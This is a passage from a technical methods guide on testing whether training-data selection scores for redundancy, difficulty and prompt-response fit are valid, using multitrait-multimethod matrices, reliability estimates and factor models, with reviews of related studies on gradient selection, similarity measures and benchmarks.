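A word's rarity depends on which texts supply the word counts. In a mostly English pool, ordinary Swahili words are rare, so every Swahili answer would look difficult. Counting words separately within each language solves this.

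*EviDial* (2026) shows how much a multitrait-multimethod matrix can differ between languages. Its large multitrait-multimethod analysis used depression interviews, not training data. Five model-based procedures judged whether a transcript gave enough information to assess each of nine symptoms.

| Average correlation | All transcripts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same symptom, different procedures | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
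| Different symptoms, same procedure | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The overall figure of 0.31 describes neither language well. The cause of the gap between the languages is unclear because the Chinese and English transcripts came from different sources with different clinical questionnaires. A study of alignment data can avoid this problem by including sources that each contain several languages.

*EviDial* also subtracted each participant's average across scores. The correlation for the same symptom fell from 0.74 to 0.62, and the correlation for different symptoms fell from 0.31 to −0.07. Both may have fallen because some participants' transcripts contained more information about every symptom. Subtracting an average can push correlations below 0, so the small negative value means little. Because a correction like this can determine whether traits look distinct, developers should choose corrections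 before seeing the matrix.

### Estimating reliability

Xiao and colleagues explain that the correlation between two runs of a score equals its reliability if the true scores and the amount of random error both stay the same. But word overlap gives identical results every time, so rerunning it would yield a reliability of 1 and tell us nothing. A better test changes details of the procedure that shouldn't matter.

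| Method | What to change |
|---|---|
| Lexical | The rule for splitting words, the list of ignored words, the half of the pool that supplies word counts |
| Embedding | The embedding model (for a close relative), the pooling rule, capital letters and punctuation |
| Information-based | The prompt template, the random seed used to train the scoring model, the checkpoint |

*Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) distinguishes interchangeable methods from structurally different ones. Two random seeds are interchangeable, so disagreement between them is error. Agreement between lexical and embedding scores tests convergent validity because the two methods are structurally different.

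Difficulty is defined relative to a model, so it can change between checkpoints of the same run. If a model learns to multiply between its first and fourth epochs, its loss on a multiplication problem should fall, and treating that fall as measurement error would make a good score look unreliable. Comparing checkpoints from the same stage of two runs with different seeds avoids this.

Li and colleagues tested their gratitude score on 2,000 comments. They combined two related embedding models, two pooling rules and two ways of treating capitals and punctuation, which gave eight versions. The reliability of a single version was 0.85, and that of the average of all eight was 0.98. This matches the standard formula for averaging k versions with reliability R:

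k·R / [1 + (k − 1)·R].

They used the intraclass correlation instead of Pearson's because Pearson's is unaffected by a constant shift in scores. If a new template raised every loss by 0.5, the Pearson correlation between the old and new losses would still be 1. This shift wouldn't affect a pipeline that keeps the top 5 per cent, but it could change which examples a fixed cut-off removes.

Differences between losses are less reliable than the losses themselves. If two losses have equal variance, reliability R and a correlation of r, the reliability of their difference is

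(R − r) / (1 − r).

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.95 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.75. If the correlation is 0.9, the reliability of the difference drops to 0.5. The fit and redundancy cells in the information-based column are both differences of this kind. Redundancy also uses the largest fall among many contexts, which favours falls that are large by chance. Estimating the reliability of each cell shows which low correlations could result from noise.

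### Gradient selection under reworded prompts

Gu and colleagues tested whether rewording the target prompts changes which data gradient methods select. They wrote five templates for each target task and left the pool unchanged. For school mathematics, one template begins "Solve the following math problem" and labels the result "Answer", while another begins "Solve the math problem below" and labels it "Solution". With each template, the methods selected 5 per cent of the pool, about 16,500 examples.

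The test covered LESS, TracIn (which sums inner products of gradients over several checkpoints) and the study's own method, content-invariant gradient attribution (CIGA). CIGA takes gradients from the one model layer where they are both large and stable across templates, then combines the resulting ranking with an embedding-based ranking. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between selections as a percentage.

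| Target task | Llama-2-7B: LESS | TracIn | CIGA | Qwen3-4B: LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 41 | 37 | 42 | 63 | 37 | 50 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62 | 59 | 76 | 57 | 55 | 68 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69 | 70 | 72 | 49 | 51 | 67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46 | 52 | 52 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 23 | 28 | 49 | 18 | 17 | 37 |
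| Average | 48 | 49 | 58 | 40 | 36 | 49 |

Two selections of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their examples. At the LESS average of 48 per cent on Llama, two selections therefore share about 65 per cent of their examples. For GSM8K on Qwen, they share only 23 per cent, whereas random selections would share 5 per cent.

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are very unreliable. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.9, their top 5 per cent share only about 64 per cent of examples. At a correlation of 0.5, they share about 24 per cent. Under that assumption, the average overlap for LESS on Llama is consistent with a reliability of about 0.9, and the worst case with about 0.5. When the budget is small, modest changes in score can change many of the selected examples, so a developer should report both the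 correlation and the overlap at the planned budget.

Some templates do not strictly preserve content. One BBH template replaces the task's own instruction with "Answer the question below", and one of the five HellaSwag templates omits the instruction that the others include. Some of the instability may be a reasonable response to these differences.

CIGA had the highest overlap in nine of the ten comparisons; the exception was TyDiQA with Qwen, where LESS did better. Without the embedding ranking, CIGA averaged 56 and 47 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the choice of layer. But CIGA apparently used the same templates to choose the layer and to measure overlap, so new wordings would be a stricter test. The full version also mixes gradients with embeddings, so it would not fit in a single column of a multitrait-multimethod grid.

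### Test pairs with known answers

When two scores disagree, correlations on real data can't show which is right, but constructed pairs can, because their author decides in advance how they should compare. For redundancy, the most useful pairs are paraphrases that share few words and near-copies with different or opposite meanings.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a set of this kind, RedundantQA, to test similarity measures. Each item has a reference question, two paraphrases and two distractors that reuse its words but ask something else. For "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?", one paraphrase is "Which process produces ATP from sugar molecules?" and one distractor is "What process stores glucose in cells?". They wrote a few items by hand and had a language model generate 100 for each of four subjects. The same model then checked which questions had the same answer, and experts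 reviewed the results. This left 255 of the 400 items, including only 39 in economics.

Even after this process, at least one published example has a problem. It pairs a question about how government spending affects aggregate demand with a distractor about how it affects government debt. The distractor should have a different answer, but the natural answer to both is "Increases it". A measure that takes answers into account could reasonably give the pair a high similarity score.

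A developer could build similar sets from alignment data, pairing each original with a paraphrase and a near-copy that has a different meaning, and then measure how often the paraphrase scores as more similar to the original than the near-copy does. Guessing would give 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for 255 sets. The sets should include long responses, where adding one "not" barely changes the word overlap, and refusals that share a stock sentence but give different rationales.

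Fit and difficulty need their own tests. Swapping the answers to "What is the capital of Peru?" and "What is the capital of Chile?" should lower fit and raise loss for both examples. The rarity of the response words can't change across the pair, because it still contains the same two responses. Sums with more digits can test whether difficulty scores rise when the wording stays almost constant.

Human annotators should check constructed items before developers draw conclusions from them. *EviDial* edited transcripts so that each should lead to a known judgement. Human annotators recovered the intended judgement in 80 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit, while individual language models did so in 4 to 28 per cent. Without the human results, unclear edits could have explained the models' failures.

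### Human ratings and their reliability

Human ratings can serve as an outside check on the grid or as a fourth method, but they contain error too. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the ratings' reliability alongside any correlation with a score. If one rater's judgements have a reliability of 0.5, a score with a reliability of 0.9 can't be expected to correlate with them above 0.67. Averaging the judgements of three such raters raises the reliability to 0.75 and the limit to 0.82.

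Raters should have the written definition of the trait but not see the scores. If the same person rates all three traits, a general impression of the example can affect every rating, so a study with enough raters should assign different people to different traits. Ratings work best for redundancy and fit, because a person can read two texts and judge whether one repeats or answers the other. They are weaker evidence about difficulty, because what a person finds hard may be easy for the model.

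## Reading the matrix and separating trait from method

Once every sampled example has nine scores, the 36 correlations between those scores form the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives four tests for reading it.

| Test | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Scores for the same trait correlate across methods, clearly above zero and strongly enough to justify further work. |
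| Cross-method | Two scores for the same trait correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method. |
| Within-method | A score correlates more strongly with another method's score for the same trait than with its own method's scores for other traits. |
| Pattern | The pairs of traits that correlate most strongly under one method also do so under the others. |

The agreement test provides evidence of convergent validity, and the other three provide evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the cross-method test, which they said might seem too obvious to state. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. The two methods correlated at 0.16 or less on every trait, while ratings of different traits correlated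 at 0.63 to 0.78. Only school drive passed the cross-method test.

### A worked matrix

The invented matrix below has the same correlations for every trait, so that only the methods differ. The methods are lexical (L), embedding (E) and information-based (I), and the traits are redundancy (R), difficulty (D) and prompt-response fit (F). Bold marks correlations between scores for the same trait, and brackets mark reliabilities.

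| | L-R | L-D | L-F | E-R | E-D | E-F | I-R | I-D | I-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-R | (0.74) | | | | | | | | |
| L-D | 0.54 | (0.74) | | | | | | | |
| L-F | 0.54 | 0.54 | (0.74) | | | | | | |
| E-R | **0.35** | 0.07 | 0.07 | (0.65) | | | | | |
| E-D | 0.07 | **0.35** | 0.07 | 0.26 | (0.65) | | | | |
| E-F | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.35** | 0.26 | 0.26 | (0.65) | | | |
| I-R | **0.30** | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.08 | (0.72) | | |
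| I-D | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.06 | 0.08 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.43 | (0.72) | |
| I-F | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.42** | 0.43 | 0.43 | (0.72) |

Real scores would be less regular. For example, information-based scores that share a loss can have negative correlations by construction.

All nine bold values lie between 0.30 and 0.42, which would be clearly above zero in a sample of 2,000 independent examples. Whether 0.35 is strong enough is a matter of judgement. If the lexical and embedding redundancy scores followed a joint normal distribution, the most redundant tenth of the pool by one score would share about 24 per cent of its examples with the most redundant tenth by the other, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

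The scores pass the cross-method test easily. The lexical and embedding scores for redundancy correlate at 0.35, and each correlates at only 0.07 with the other method's scores for difficulty and fit. The other two pairs of methods have similar gaps, 0.30 against 0.06 and 0.42 against 0.08.

The within-method test separates the three methods.

| Method | Same trait, other methods | Different traits, same method | Result |
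|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.54 | Fails |
| Embedding | 0.35 and 0.42 | 0.26 | Passes |
| Information-based | 0.30 and 0.42 | 0.43 | Fails |

The lexical redundancy score correlates more strongly with the lexical difficulty score than with any other measure of redundancy. A filter using it would select partly on whatever the lexical scores share, possibly text length. The information-based scores fail the embedding comparison by only 0.01, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 2,000, but they clearly fail the lexical comparison, by 0.13.

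Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the within-method test was probably typical of research on individual differences. A failure shows that the method has a large effect on a score, but the score may still contain useful information about the trait it is meant to measure.

The invented matrix is too regular for the pattern test, which needs traits that differ in how strongly they correlate. Suppose instead that the correlations of redundancy with difficulty, redundancy with fit, and difficulty with fit were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 among lexical scores, and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 among embedding scores. The lexical correlations are all higher, but the pattern is the same. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, measure how similar the patterns are with a profile similarity index, which is the correlation between the two lists of correlations and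 equals 1 in this example.

With three traits, each list has only three numbers, and about one in seven pairs of random lists would have an index above 0.9. The test is more informative with many traits. Campbell and Fiske applied it to 22 personality traits, which form 231 pairs, and found that the pattern in people's self-ratings correlated at 0.84 with the pattern in their teammates' ratings.

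### What can distort the tests

The lexical and embedding methods in the worked matrix share no method variance. Suppose instead that both responded to length, and that this added 0.14 to every correlation between them. Their agreement on redundancy would rise from 0.35 to 0.49, and a developer who had measured only redundancy would think the scores had improved. But the correlation between lexical redundancy and embedding difficulty would also rise, from 0.07 to 0.21, so the gap between the two correlations would still be 0.28.

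For this reason, Campbell and Fiske put more weight on the gap than on the size of the agreement. They also warned that a zero correlation between different traits measured by different methods doesn't prove that the traits and the methods are both independent, because a negative correlation between traits can cancel a positive one between methods. This could happen with difficulty and redundancy if unusual examples tend to be harder and less redundant.

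A sample with too little variation also weakens correlations. If earlier filtering reduces the standard deviation of one score to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of r becomes approximately

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²).

If an earlier deduplication step had halved the spread of the lexical redundancy scores, their correlation with the embedding redundancy scores would fall from 0.35 to 0.18, although neither measure had become worse. If the same step left the spread of the difficulty and fit scores unchanged, redundancy would look like the least valid trait. Campbell and Fiske considered this uneven loss of range a greater hazard than an equal loss on every trait. A developer can avoid it by sampling from the pool before any filtering.

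The distinction between trait and method also depends on the purpose of the study. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with a 1936 study of a test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with different subtests of mental alertness were higher, at 0.29 to 0.40, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske regrouped the same 15 correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social content as one of two methods, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Similarly, length is method variance in a redundancy score but would be the trait in a measure of verbosity.

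### Correcting for unreliability

The standard correction for random error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(R₁·R₂).

For the lexical and embedding scores of one trait, this gives

0.35 / √(0.74 × 0.65) = 0.50.

The correction for attenuation estimates how strongly the two scores would correlate if neither contained random error. The corrected correlation is well below 1, even though both scores measure the same trait, because the correction does not remove method variance.

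Correction can change the outcome of a close test. Here it raises the agreement between embedding and information-based scores from 0.42 to 0.61, and the correlation between different information-based scores from 0.43 to 0.60. The information-based scores narrowly failed this comparison before correction and narrowly pass it afterward. They still fail the comparison with lexical scores, where the agreement is 0.41, below the same 0.60. A margin that reverses this easily is a poor basis for a developer's decision.

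The correction can also mislead if the reliability estimates are wrong. Xiao and colleagues point out that a common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, is only a lower bound unless every item is equally related to the true score. Suppose the estimates for the lexical and embedding scores were 0.5 and 0.4, well below the true values. The corrected correlation would be 0.78 instead of 0.50. With the same estimates, an observed correlation of 0.50 would become 1.12, which is impossible. The opposite error occurs when a developer reruns a deterministic score, obtains a reliability of 1 and makes no correction.

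The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske noted that errors within one method tend to correlate, which raises the correlations between different traits. If two information-based scores contain the same loss, for example, an error in that loss affects both. Their correlation would then already be too high, and the correction would raise it further.

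The corrected value of 0.50 is useful for judging whether two methods measure the same trait. Even if the correction is accurate, the observed 0.35 is a better guide to how much two filters would agree, because a pipeline filters with scores that include random error.

Marsh and colleagues avoid the formula by using several versions of each measure, such as those used to estimate reliability, and estimating the correlations between the error-free parts that each measure's versions share. Their method also gives a standard error for each comparison, so a researcher can test whether one group of correlations is larger than another.

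They applied it to 18,047 school students, treating self-concept, interest and similar constructs as traits and five school subjects as methods. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the correlation between different traits in the same subject. The 0.04 difference is statistically clear in such a large sample, but it is only modest evidence for separate traits.

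### Separating the variance

A factor model goes further by estimating how much of each score comes from its trait and how much from its method. It treats a standardised score as

score = λ × trait + μ × method + error.

The loadings λ and μ are the strengths of the two influences, and their squares are the shares of variance each influence explains. The worked matrix comes from the loadings below, with a correlation of φ = 0.2 between traits and none between methods.

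| Method | λ | μ | Trait variance | Method variance | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.5 | 0.7 | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| Embedding | 0.7 | 0.4 | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| Information-based | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% | 36% | 28% |

These numbers reproduce each kind of entry in the matrix:

- same trait, lexical and embedding: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35
- different traits, both lexical: 0.5² × 0.2 + 0.7² = 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.54
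- different traits, lexical and embedding: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07.

Reliability is the sum of trait and method variance, because both are stable. The lexical scores can therefore be the most reliable of the three, at 0.74, while containing the least information about their traits, so a developer who chose a method by its reliability would choose the one that measures the traits worst.

In practice, a researcher knows the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. If the methods don't correlate with one another, this is simple arithmetic. The squared trait loading of the lexical scores is

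(0.35 × 0.30) / 0.42 = 0.25.

The correlation between traits is 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.2, and the lexical method variance is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. This calculation requires three methods. With only lexical and embedding scores, a researcher would know that the two trait loadings multiply to 0.35, but couldn't tell whether they were, for example, 0.5 and 0.7 or 0.4 and 0.875.

### Why the full model often fails

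Real methods may well correlate, as when lexical and embedding scores both respond to length, so the full factor model allows correlations among methods as well as among traits. Two quite different solutions produce the worked matrix, even though nine scores supply 45 variances and correlations to estimate only 33 unknowns.

| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Trait loadings (L, E, I) | 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.63, 0.54 |
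| Method loadings (L, E, I) | 0.70, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.51, 0.66 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.2 | 0 |
| Correlations between methods (L-E, L-I, E-I) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.19, 0.12, 0.25 |

In the alternative solution, the correlation between the lexical and embedding scores for redundancy is 0.45 × 0.63 + 0.73 × 0.51 × 0.19, which is again 0.35. Many solutions between these two fit just as well. We therefore can't tell from the matrix whether the traits or the methods are related, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

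Software estimates a factor model by adjusting the unknowns until the predicted correlations match the observed ones. If many solutions fit equally well, the software may never settle on one. Real matrices are less regular than this one, so they may have a single best solution, but that solution can depend on small chance differences. The software may then return an impossible result, such as a negative variance, or estimates with very large standard errors.

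Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, measured how often the full model gives a usable solution. They built 255 matrices from a survey that questioned 1,556 teenage boys four times, treating each round as a method, and another 180 from simulated data. The model gave a usable solution for 24 per cent of the real matrices and 22 per cent of the simulated ones. It nearly always failed when both the matrix and the sample were small.

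A grid of three traits and three methods is small by this standard, because the factor model has to estimate six factors from nine scores. Adding a fourth trait or method would give it twelve scores for seven factors. Developers can reduce the problem of chance differences by scoring thousands of examples, far more than the median of 124 people in one set of 21 published matrices that Marsh and Bailey cite.

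### Two simpler models

The correlated-uniqueness model divides each score into a part that comes from the trait and a remainder, called the uniqueness. It has no method factors and instead lets the remainders correlate if their scores share a method. In the worked matrix, the trait explains 25 per cent of the variance in a lexical score, so the remainder has a variance of 0.75. The remainders of two lexical scores have a covariance of 0.49, so their correlation is 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65, which indicates a strong method effect.

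Marsh and Bailey obtained usable solutions from this model for 99 per cent of the real matrices and 96 per cent of the simulated ones. In the simulated data, where they knew the correct answers, its estimates were also more accurate than those of the full model, even when both gave usable solutions. Ordinary statistical software can fit the model, and Stata's manual includes an example using measures of three personality disorders.

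The correlated-uniqueness model is stable because it assumes that different methods don't correlate. If they do, it can attribute the shared method variance to the trait. In the earlier example where length added 0.14 to every correlation between lexical and embedding scores, the same-trait correlations would give lexical scores a trait share of

(0.49 × 0.30) / 0.42 = 0.35,

although the true share is 0.25. The model would also fit badly in that case, because the different pairs of methods would imply different correlations between the traits, so a developer should check the fit before using the estimates.

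With three traits, the correlated-uniqueness model is equivalent to one with uncorrelated method factors, because each method has three correlations between remainders and three method loadings. With four traits, each method has six correlations but only four loadings, so a researcher can test whether a method has one general effect on all its scores or several separate ones, such as length affecting two scores and format affecting another two.

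The other common alternative leaves out the method factor for one method, which the researcher chooses as the reference. The model defines each trait as the reference method measures it, and the remaining method factors represent what the other methods measure differently. This suits a study with a trusted standard, such as careful human ratings, because the researcher could see how far each automatic score departs from it.

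No method in the worked matrix can serve as the reference in the simplest version of this model, which uses one score per cell. The correlations across methods imply that the traits correlate at 0.2. A reference method has no method factor, so its scores for different traits could correlate at 0.2 at most, but the lowest such correlation within any method is 0.26.

A version with several scores per cell can fit, but the choice of reference method then determines what "trait" means. The traits would correlate at 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73 with lexical scores as the reference and at 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40 with embedding scores. Both figures include the reference method's own bias, and the true correlation is 0.2.

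Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree about which factor model to use. They argue that the original four tests remain useful alongside any of the models, preferably with correlations corrected for error. The four tests don't depend on whether an algorithm converges. A developer who fits several models and gets different trait shares should report the range, because the data don't support one result over the others.

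### Expert and machine ratings of summaries

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues applied the design to 1,700 news article summaries generated by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance on a five-point scale. The language models involved are now old, so the results are useful mainly as an early demonstration of the method.

Xiao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares how two raters order each pair of models. Different experts' ratings of the same trait correlated at 0.40 to 0.81, with the weakest agreement on fluency. An individual expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between experts on coherence. They concluded that experts might be rating one underlying quality under two names. Their four-trait factor model fitted well but put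 the correlation between coherence and relevance at 0.86.

Coherence ratings from one expert correlated almost as strongly with relevance ratings from another (0.65 on average) as with relevance ratings from the same expert (0.67). The overlap between the two traits therefore doesn't come mainly from individual experts giving both similar marks based on a general impression of each model. Either the more coherent models also wrote more relevant summaries, or all three experts understood the two words in similar ways.

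The matrix also fails the cross-method test in one case. One expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other experts' fluency ratings, but at 0.74 with another expert's relevance ratings.

Xiao and colleagues then compared the experts with G-Eval, a procedure that asks a language model to grade each trait, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.62 on average across the three methods. Within a single method, scores for different traits correlated at 0.52 for the experts, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for GPT-4. The experts therefore pass the within-method test on average, while both versions of G-Eval fail it. GPT-4's coherence score also correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for both) than with their coherence ratings (0.65).

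With only 17 models to rank, Kendall's tau has a standard error of about 0.18 when there is no true relationship, so a difference of 0.10 between two values means little. The consistent pattern across many pairs of traits is stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the one dataset they used, and they recommend that researchers keep collecting evidence of validity as models and uses change.

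### Format and concept in 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a much larger study, of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, but its design is further from a complete grid. Before comparing correlations within and between concepts, they removed four benchmarks on which the top models barely outscored the middling ones, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format. This left 48 benchmarks.

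Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked models similarly, while those for the same safety concept agreed less. But apart from summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed just as strongly as benchmarks for the same one, so the capability benchmarks show convergence without discrimination. A study of a single capability would have missed this. Refusal and over-refusal, however, were clearly distinct, since models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42.

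Desai and colleagues tested for method effects in two ways. The first used benchmarks of race and gender bias. If these measured two separate biases, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with race scores from their own benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by 0.72 on average, which is a very large failure of the within-method test.

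They then looked at benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which came in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. They used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a model or not, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for a shared concept fell to −0.058.

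This result held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the advantage of format was larger among the later models. It also held when a different language model regraded some of the answers.

But the regression may not fully separate format from concept. The model-graded benchmarks all concern safety, so in this comparison only refusal benchmarks have that format. Some of the format's apparent effect could therefore come from refusal itself. The most useful case is a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, which grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than the other refusal benchmarks. This supports the format explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

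Desai and colleagues add that many benchmark creators define their concepts vaguely, so weak agreement may mean that two benchmarks measure different but legitimate versions of a concept. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability. A strong model tends to do well on most benchmarks, which raises correlations between different capabilities and makes the capabilities harder to distinguish.

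## What tests of similarity measures have found

The closest thing to a block of a multitrait-multimethod matrix for similarity scores comes from research on training data attribution, the task of identifying which training examples most influenced a model's answer. Many attribution methods score how similar each example is to the prompt and answer.

### Twelve scores on the same instruction data

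Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods: three lexical scores, two embedding models, three scores based on the trained model's internal states and four based on gradients, including the version in LESS. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. One dataset was the general instruction mixture for OLMo 2, which is based on the public dataset Tülu 3, and two were Tülu 3's mathematics and code subsets. They compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random examples from each dataset.

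Each method ranks the training examples by their similarity to a given test example. Schoenegger and Roth calculated the rank correlation between each pair of methods and averaged it over the test examples. Methods from different families agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. The two embedding models agreed well with each other, but the gradient methods agreed much less among themselves. These patterns varied little between models and datasets.

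Noise could lower the correlations, since Gu and colleagues found that rewording the target prompts changes which examples gradient methods select. But even with reliabilities of only 0.5 for gradient scores and 0.9 for embedding scores, the two could correlate at up to 0.67 if they measured the same property. A correlation near 0 therefore suggests that they measure different properties. *GradientSpace* (2025) supports this with 500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark, where the cosine between the sentences' embeddings did not predict the cosine between their gradients in Llama 2 7B. This is weaker evidence about alignment data because the pairs are not instruction-response examples.

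Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. For each test example, they drew 2,000 random pairs, fitted a regression to 80 per cent of them and measured its accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of lexical and embedding scores passed 0.65. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of examples even when their full rankings barely correlate.

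The regression may make the methods look more interchangeable than they are. It has one input, the difference between the first method's two scores, and one weight, so it can do little except follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy should be about

(1 + |τ|) / 2,

where τ is Kendall's tau between the two rankings for that test example. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a τ of 0.3 in either direction, or a linear correlation of about 0.45 if the scores are normally distributed. If τ were 0.5 for half of the test examples and −0.5 for the other half, the average would be 0 and the accuracy 0.75, although the methods contradicted each other half the time. A developer couldn't replace one method with the other without knowing, for each test example, whether to reverse the ranking.

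Schoenegger and Roth then read the nearest neighbours found by four of the methods in 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched examples because they shared a repeated instruction or a template for describing a persona. The gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods often placed refusals, statements that information was missing and answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date close together, even when their topics differed. Replacing word overlap with embeddings may therefore not be enough to stop deduplication from removing refusals.

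### Paraphrases and look-alikes

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested several similarity measures on RedundantQA, where the paraphrases share few words with the original question and the distractors share many. They first gave every measure exact duplicates. Word-pair overlap caught 96.3 per cent of them and every other measure caught all of them, so testing only on duplicates would have missed almost all of the differences described below.

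| Measure | True matches identified (%) | False matches identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word pairs | 4.5 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM embedding | 54.1 | 21.1 |
| gte-Qwen2 embedding | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| Phi-3 hidden state, question only | 22.7 | 45.5 |
| Phi-3 hidden state, question and answer | 52.9 | 20.2 |
| Gradients | 47.9 | 5.8 |
| Right or wrong answers from many models | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Predictive similarity | 77.7 | 2.1 |

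A measure that matches almost nothing also makes few false matches, so the two columns need to be read together. Word overlap mostly matched the distractors, as its formula implies. On true matches, the two embedding models differed more from each other than MiniLM did from the gradient measure. gte-Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters, made more false matches than true ones, while the far smaller MiniLM did the reverse. But MiniLM's results depended on the subject. It identified 66.2 per cent of true matches and 12.7 per cent of false ones on history questions, but 24.3 per cent of true matches and 51.4 per cent of false ones on economics questions. The economics part is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

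Predictive similarity did best by a wide margin, but it used the correct answer, while most of the embeddings saw only the question. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues added the answer to the Phi-3 embedding's input, its true matches more than doubled and its false matches fell by more than half. Some of the remaining gap may arise because predictive similarity compares a model's predictions along the correct answer, which is identical for a question and its paraphrase in the published examples. In alignment data, two answers to the same question usually have different wording and may run to hundreds of words, so predictive similarity could lose part of its lead.

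In a second test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues clustered questions using each measure and compared the clusters with the true subjects, using an index that is 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match. Predictive similarity scored 60.4, MiniLM 55.8 and gradients 6.5. The researchers count the low gradient score as a failure, which it is for their purpose of dividing a benchmark into subjects, but it is closer to a success for a redundancy score that should ignore shared topic. The gradient measure identified nearly half of the paraphrases, made few false matches and hardly responded to subject, which is some evidence of discriminant validity.

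Predictive similarity also depends on the model that makes the predictions. Scores from two models in the same family, computed on the same pairs of questions, had an average rank correlation of 0.58 across 18 benchmarks. The lowest averages were 0.24 on StrategyQA and 0.33 on BoolQ. Both benchmarks consist of yes-or-no questions, whose short, uniform answers leave little for the measure to compare.

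Newer embedding models do better on some of these contrasts. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the original's words. A model succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, a 12-billion-parameter embedding model, were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Such changes can reverse an instruction or make a correct answer wrong.

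Rizwan and colleagues ran the same test on each layer of ordinary language models. Instruction tuning helped in the later layers, but word overlap still caused errors in every layer. On the entity test, averaging the token vectors worked better than taking the last one. A pipeline that measures similarity with the last hidden state of the model to be trained therefore uses one of the weaker options.

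### Is the negation test fair?

Many researchers have reported that embeddings handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose embeddings have high cosine similarity. It attributes this to embedding methods learning words from their contexts, since a word and its opposite tend to occur in the same contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple example of this kind.

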